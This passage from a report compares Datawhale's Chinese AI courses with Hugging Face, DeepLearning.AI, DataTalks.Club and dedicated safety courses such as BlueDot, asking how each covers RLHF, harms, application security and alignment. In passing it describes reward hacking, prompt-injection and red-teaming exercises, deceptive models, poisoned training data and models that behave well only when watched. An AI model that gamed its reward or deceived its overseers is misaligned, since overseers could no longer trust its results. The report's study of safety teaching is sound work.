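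Closing the gap would not take much, because Chapter 11 of hello-agents already has the mathematics, the code and an exercise on reward hacking. With two or three more pages, the chapter could have learners train a model on a flawed reward, watch the score rise while the answers get worse, and then ask how they would have noticed if they could not check the answers themselves. That would move hello-agents from "mentioned" to "practised" on reward hacking, though deception and the oversight of stronger systems would still need a chapter of their own.

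### What learners want, and what they know

So-large-lm had 4,023 GitHub stars in February 2025, and SourcePulse's *so-large-lm* lists 7,796 around January 2026. Hello-agents, which is two years younger, had more than twice that many about five months after it opened. So-large-lm gained about 80 stars a week between its two counts, while hello-agents averaged about 1,400 a week from its opening to November 2026.

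This is weak evidence that learners are more interested in agents than in harms. Most of so-large-lm is about architecture, data and training, so people may star it without any interest in chapters 9 to 12. Hello-agents also covers a fashionable subject and spent many days on GitHub's trending list. So-large-lm, the older course, was still growing, and faster in 2025 than before. Part of the reason may be that Datawhale recommends it to readers of self-llm who want more theory. The introduction to hello-agents doesn't link to so-large-lm, so the largest audience isn't directed to the chapters on harms.

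The topics learners choose to write about are slightly better evidence. Hello-agents has a section of 15 community contributions on subjects such as context engineering, low-code tools and job interviews. None has a title about safety or harms. However, editors choose the entries, and people tend to write about the subject of the course they are taking.

At least one learner has read the harms material closely and published notes on it, written in English under a Chinese title, *【Datawhale 大模型基础】第三章 大型语言模型的有害性(危害)*. The notes begin with three reasons why it is hard to weigh a technology's benefits against its harms: both are difficult to quantify, they fall unequally on different people, and it is unclear what authority decision-makers have to trade one for the other. The GRPO exercise leaves out a question very close to the third. A similar post on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, covers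 the environmental chapter and may be by the same person.

We can't judge the tens of thousands of people who join a camp from one or two careful readers. Datawhale could easily test learners directly, because it already has them check in during its study groups. Before and after chapter 11, it could ask them to explain how a model might earn a high reward while failing at its task, and who decided what the reward should be. Hello-agents had 72 open issues in July 2026, and anyone could count how many include a question about safety.

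## How does Datawhale compare with Hugging Face, DeepLearning.AI and courses devoted to AI safety?

Datawhale's courses cover the alignment problem only briefly, as do most practical AI courses elsewhere. Hugging Face, DeepLearning.AI and DataTalks.Club teach people to build with AI, and none of their main courses is about alignment. DeepLearning.AI offers more than Datawhale on RLHF with real human preferences and on attacks against applications. Courses devoted to safety cover alignment in much more depth but reach far fewer people.

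### Money, authors and certificates

Hugging Face is a company that hosts open AI models, maintains popular software for running them, and offers free courses on language models, agents, deep reinforcement learning and several other subjects. Ten people, nearly all of them Hugging Face engineers, wrote the language-model course, which has 12 chapters. The *LLM Course documentation* suggests six to eight hours for each chapter, or 72 to 96 hours in all. The course has no ads and no certificate. Hugging Face benefits when learners get used to its software, as Alibaba does through Datawhale's camps.

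DeepLearning.AI is a teaching company started in 2017 by Andrew Ng, who had already co-founded the course platform Coursera. According to *Courses*, a page on Ng's website, it has more than 150 programmes, from one-hour short courses to professional certificates, made with technology companies. Many courses are free to take, but completion certificates and some labs and quizzes require a paid Pro membership.

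Datawhale's format is most like that of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Both publish free open-source courses and run them for cohorts. DataTalks.Club's courses last six to 16 weeks, much longer than a Datawhale study group. Learners in a live cohort usually do homework, review one another's work and build a project, and those who meet the requirements get a certificate. DataTalks.Club also names its sponsors, mostly makers of data software, so its funding sources are clearer than Datawhale's.

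| | Who pays | Who writes | Language | Certificate | Audience figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datawhale | Not public | Volunteers | Mostly Chinese | At some camps | Over 100,000 in its summer camps |
| Hugging Face | The company | Mostly staff | English, with volunteer translations | None for the LLM course | None for the LLM course |
| DeepLearning.AI | Learners and businesses | Staff and partner companies | Mostly English | With Pro | Over 1.2 million enrolled in 2025 |
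| DataTalks.Club | Sponsors and partners | Organisers and community | English | For completing a live cohort | Over 94,000 members |

The licences differ too. Hugging Face's course has an Apache 2 licence, so a training company that gave credit could sell a class based on it. Datawhale's llm-cookbook, the Chinese version of Ng's courses, has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence.

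### Stars, enrolments and members

The DeepLearning.AI team's year-end message, *Thank You for Learning With Us This Year* (2025), reports over 300,000 learners that year in the course *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*. The Chinese version of that course is part of llm-cookbook, which had 24,400 GitHub stars in July 2026. People have to enrol to take the original but can read the Chinese version without starring it, so the two figures don't measure readership in the same way.

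About 79,000 of DataTalks.Club's members have joined its Slack chat. People rarely leave a chat group when they lose interest, so the membership total includes many who are no longer active.

Stars are the only measure available for both Datawhale and DataTalks.Club. In July 2026, Datawhale's six most-starred repositories had about 197,000 stars, two and a half times as many as DataTalks.Club's six courses had around the same time. But DataTalks.Club's largest course is on data engineering, a less fashionable subject than agents, so star counts can't show which community teaches more people.

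DeepLearning.AI's published figures differ. *Courses* gives a total of more than seven million learners for Ng's courses, while *For Business*, a sales page, gives over 10 million. One figure may be older, or the two may cover different courses. Some of these people may have learned from Ng before DeepLearning.AI existed, so the 2025 enrolment figure is a better guide to its present audience.

### How Ng's courses reached Chinese readers

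According to Ecosyste.ms, Datawhale opened the llm-cookbook repository on 28 April 2023, within days of the release of Ng's prompt-writing course. *面向开发者的 ChatGPT 提示工程*, a page based on Datawhale's early notes, explains that developers urgently needed to learn to build applications on language models. The project also shared Chinese subtitles for the course videos and bilingual subtitle files, which it labelled unofficial.

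The project then grew to at least nine courses, according to GitCode's article on its licence, *LLM Cookbook开源协议解析*. The four required courses cover prompt writing, building systems with ChatGPT, and two uses of LangChain, a library that connects language models to data and tools. The five electives cover fine-tuning, evaluation, demos, agents and advanced prompting.

Besides translating, Datawhale's volunteers adapted the code, got it running again and added Chinese prompts so that learners could compare how a model handles Chinese and English, according to SourcePulse's *llm-cookbook*. This was worth doing because a prompt that works well in English may not work as well in Chinese.

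llm-cookbook probably includes some safety material. The original version of its second required course, *Building Systems With The ChatGPT API*, has an eight-minute lesson on moderation. Learners send a user's message to an OpenAI classifier that flags categories such as hate and self-harm. They also write prompts to detect attempts to override the developer's instructions. Chinese notes on the course include the moderation code, so the lesson is very likely in the translation too. If so, llm-cookbook should be rated "practised" for application security.

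DeepLearning.AI's courses on RLHF and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) are not among the nine. In the RLHF course, learners examine a set of human preferences, use RLHF to tune Meta's Llama 2 and compare the result with the original model, according to a learner's notes, *基于Google Vertex AI 和 Llama 2进行RLHF训练和评估*. Hello-agents explains RLHF but doesn't have learners practise it. In the 79-minute *Red Teaming LLM Applications*, learners attack several chatbots with prompt injections, then automate the attacks with an open-source library from the testing company Giskard.

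GitCode's article is about licensing, so it may not list every course. If the list is complete, the volunteers translated a course on fine-tuning but not the one on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One possible reason is that the RLHF course runs on Google's cloud, which is hard to use from mainland China. That can't be the whole explanation, because the volunteers translated the courses that depend on OpenAI, which doesn't officially serve mainland China either.

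They are unlikely to fill the gap now. In May 2026 beam's tracking page, *datawhalechina/llm-cookbook*, listed the project as "dying" after about a year without a change. Datawhale has largely moved on to writing its own courses, and demand seems similar in Chinese and English. DeepLearning.AI's five most popular courses of 2025 included two on agents and one on making software by instructing an AI, the subjects of Datawhale's hello-agents and easy-vibe. Datawhale still borrows from Ng occasionally. *吴恩达的翻译Agent项目,复现教程来了!* (郭, 2025) shows readers how to rebuild Ng's translation agent, which lets users change the tone or fix the translation of technical terms by editing a prompt.

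Hugging Face and Datawhale share less. Volunteers have started 19 translations of Hugging Face's language-model course and finished three, including the one into Simplified Chinese. Hugging Face credits the Chinese translation to three GitHub accounts and doesn't mention Datawhale, although the account holders could be members. Datawhale has a robotics course that covers SmolVLA, a Hugging Face model for controlling robots, but this uses Hugging Face's technology rather than its teaching. Hugging Face has closer ties with DeepLearning.AI, whose catalogue, *AI Courses*, includes lessons on Hugging Face's tools for compressing models and building agents. Hugging Face also recommends a DeepLearning.AI programme to people who finish its own course.

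### A gap that practical courses share

The table shows grades for four courses on the same scale as Datawhale's. The grades are based mostly on course outlines, so Hugging Face's course may well discuss bias within a chapter even though bias isn't in any chapter title.

| Course | RLHF and related training | LLM harms | Application security | The alignment problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: LLM Course | Practised: fine-tuning and reasoning models (ch. 10–12). RLHF: no title | No title | No title | No title |
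| DeepLearning.AI: Building Systems With The ChatGPT API | No title | No title | Practised: moderation and prompt injection | No title |
| DeepLearning.AI: Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback | Practised: RLHF | No title | No title | No title |
| DeepLearning.AI: Red Teaming LLM Applications | No title | No title | Practised: prompt injection and automated attacks | No title |

The last column has the same entry in every row. DataTalks.Club fits this pattern too, since its six courses cover machine learning, data pipelines, deployment, language models, coding tools and stock trading. Hello-agents covers alignment slightly better than these courses because it touches on reward hacking, and so-large-lm gives Datawhale unusually strong coverage of harms.

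Datawhale is clearly behind DeepLearning.AI on application security. Besides red teaming, DeepLearning.AI has courses on the quality and safety of applications and on guardrails, which are checks that block unwanted inputs or outputs. It's unclear how many people take these courses. Coursera's page for *Red Teaming LLM Applications* showed 4,164 enrolments in June 2026, but that excludes everyone who took it on DeepLearning.AI's own site, so the total could be much higher. Still, none of DeepLearning.AI's five most popular courses of 2025 was about safety.

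Part of the reason may be commercial. DeepLearning.AI makes its courses with technology companies, and a company like Giskard benefits when developers learn to test their chatbots. Few companies have a product to promote to beginners that tests whether a model behaves well only when it is being watched. Commercial incentives can't fully explain Datawhale's gap, because its volunteers can write about whatever they like. They seem to choose subjects that help people build things and find work.

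### What a dedicated course covers

BlueDot Impact is a philanthropic startup that trains people to work on AI safety. Its free course for technical people takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. In each of its six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour discussion led by a safety expert.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course starts roughly where chapter 11 of hello-agents stops. It covers RLHF, but also interpretability (studying a model's internals to work out how it reaches its answers), control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned) and scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily check).

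A participant's page from 2025, also called *Technical AI Safety*, gives more detail. The participant studied the limits of making a model safe through training, how a small amount of poisoned data can affect models of any size, and how models can deceive. The unit on evaluations covered measuring a model's worst behaviour. In Datawhale's exercise, learners instead measure average accuracy on arithmetic problems, which can be very high even when a model fails badly in rare cases.

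BlueDot's course is mostly reading and discussion, so someone who has trained a model with GRPO in hello-agents will have practical experience that many BlueDot participants lack. The two courses would go well together. BlueDot expects only a basic understanding of how developers train language models, and offers a two-hour introduction for people without it. BlueDot graduates who want practice can apply to do a project with an expert.

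BlueDot Impact has over 10,000 alumni and claims that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. That would be about 2,500 people if the rate applied to all alumni, yet BlueDot's page for its technical course lists only hundreds as now working on making AI go well. The percentage may cover only recent graduates or use a broad definition of "impactful". Many participants also apply because they already want a career in safety, so the course isn't solely responsible for these outcomes. Still, BlueDot publishes a figure for careers, which Datawhale doesn't.

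A safety course can also be much cheaper to run. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group in which teaching assistants lead small weekly sections. Participants have no work between meetings. One week covers outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training goal that matches what people want. The next covers inner alignment, or whether the trained model pursues that goal. Datawhale already has volunteers who guide study groups, so it could copy this format without hiring anyone.

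*Dive into LLMs*, a practical course from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, teaches both model-building and security. It has chapters on fine-tuning and reasoning, and others on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), watermarks that identify AI-written text, and hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Each chapter has slides and code that learners can run. AI Explorer's *Hands‑On Large‑Model Tutorial* puts the course at 34,000 stars, slightly more than Datawhale's second-largest course. The security chapters may not be what attracts people, but they evidently haven't put many off, which suggests that Datawhale could add some without losing its audience.

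### Thirty hours for a few, or one hour for many

Small groups are hard to scale. A Datawhale camp of 33,000 people would need around 4,000 groups of BlueDot's size, each with a facilitator who knew the subject. BlueDot has raised $71 million, or about $7,000 for each person it has trained, although part of that pays for grants and future work. By contrast, adding a lesson to hello-agents might take a few volunteers several weekends.

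The lesson would add much less study time than the size of its potential audience suggests. Suppose one in ten of the 86,500 accounts that had starred hello-agents by November 2026 each spent an hour on the lesson. That would be 8,650 hours, about 3% of the 300,000 hours that 10,000 people would spend on a 30-hour course. An hour is also too short to prepare anyone for alignment research, which requires knowing the methods well enough to find their faults.

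The case for the short lesson is that Hello-agents reaches people who haven't applied for a safety course, unlike BlueDot, whose participants mostly think the subject matters already. Some Hello-agents learners will write reward functions at work, and an hour might be enough to teach them to check whether a rising score means better answers. The lesson could also show the few who want to go further that the field exists.

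Those few would then need a way to continue studying. BlueDot describes its courses in English and teaches largely through live discussion, which would be hard for a learner who relies on llm-cookbook because Ng's originals are in English. A Datawhale study group that read the same material in Chinese would probably help that learner more than a link to BlueDot.
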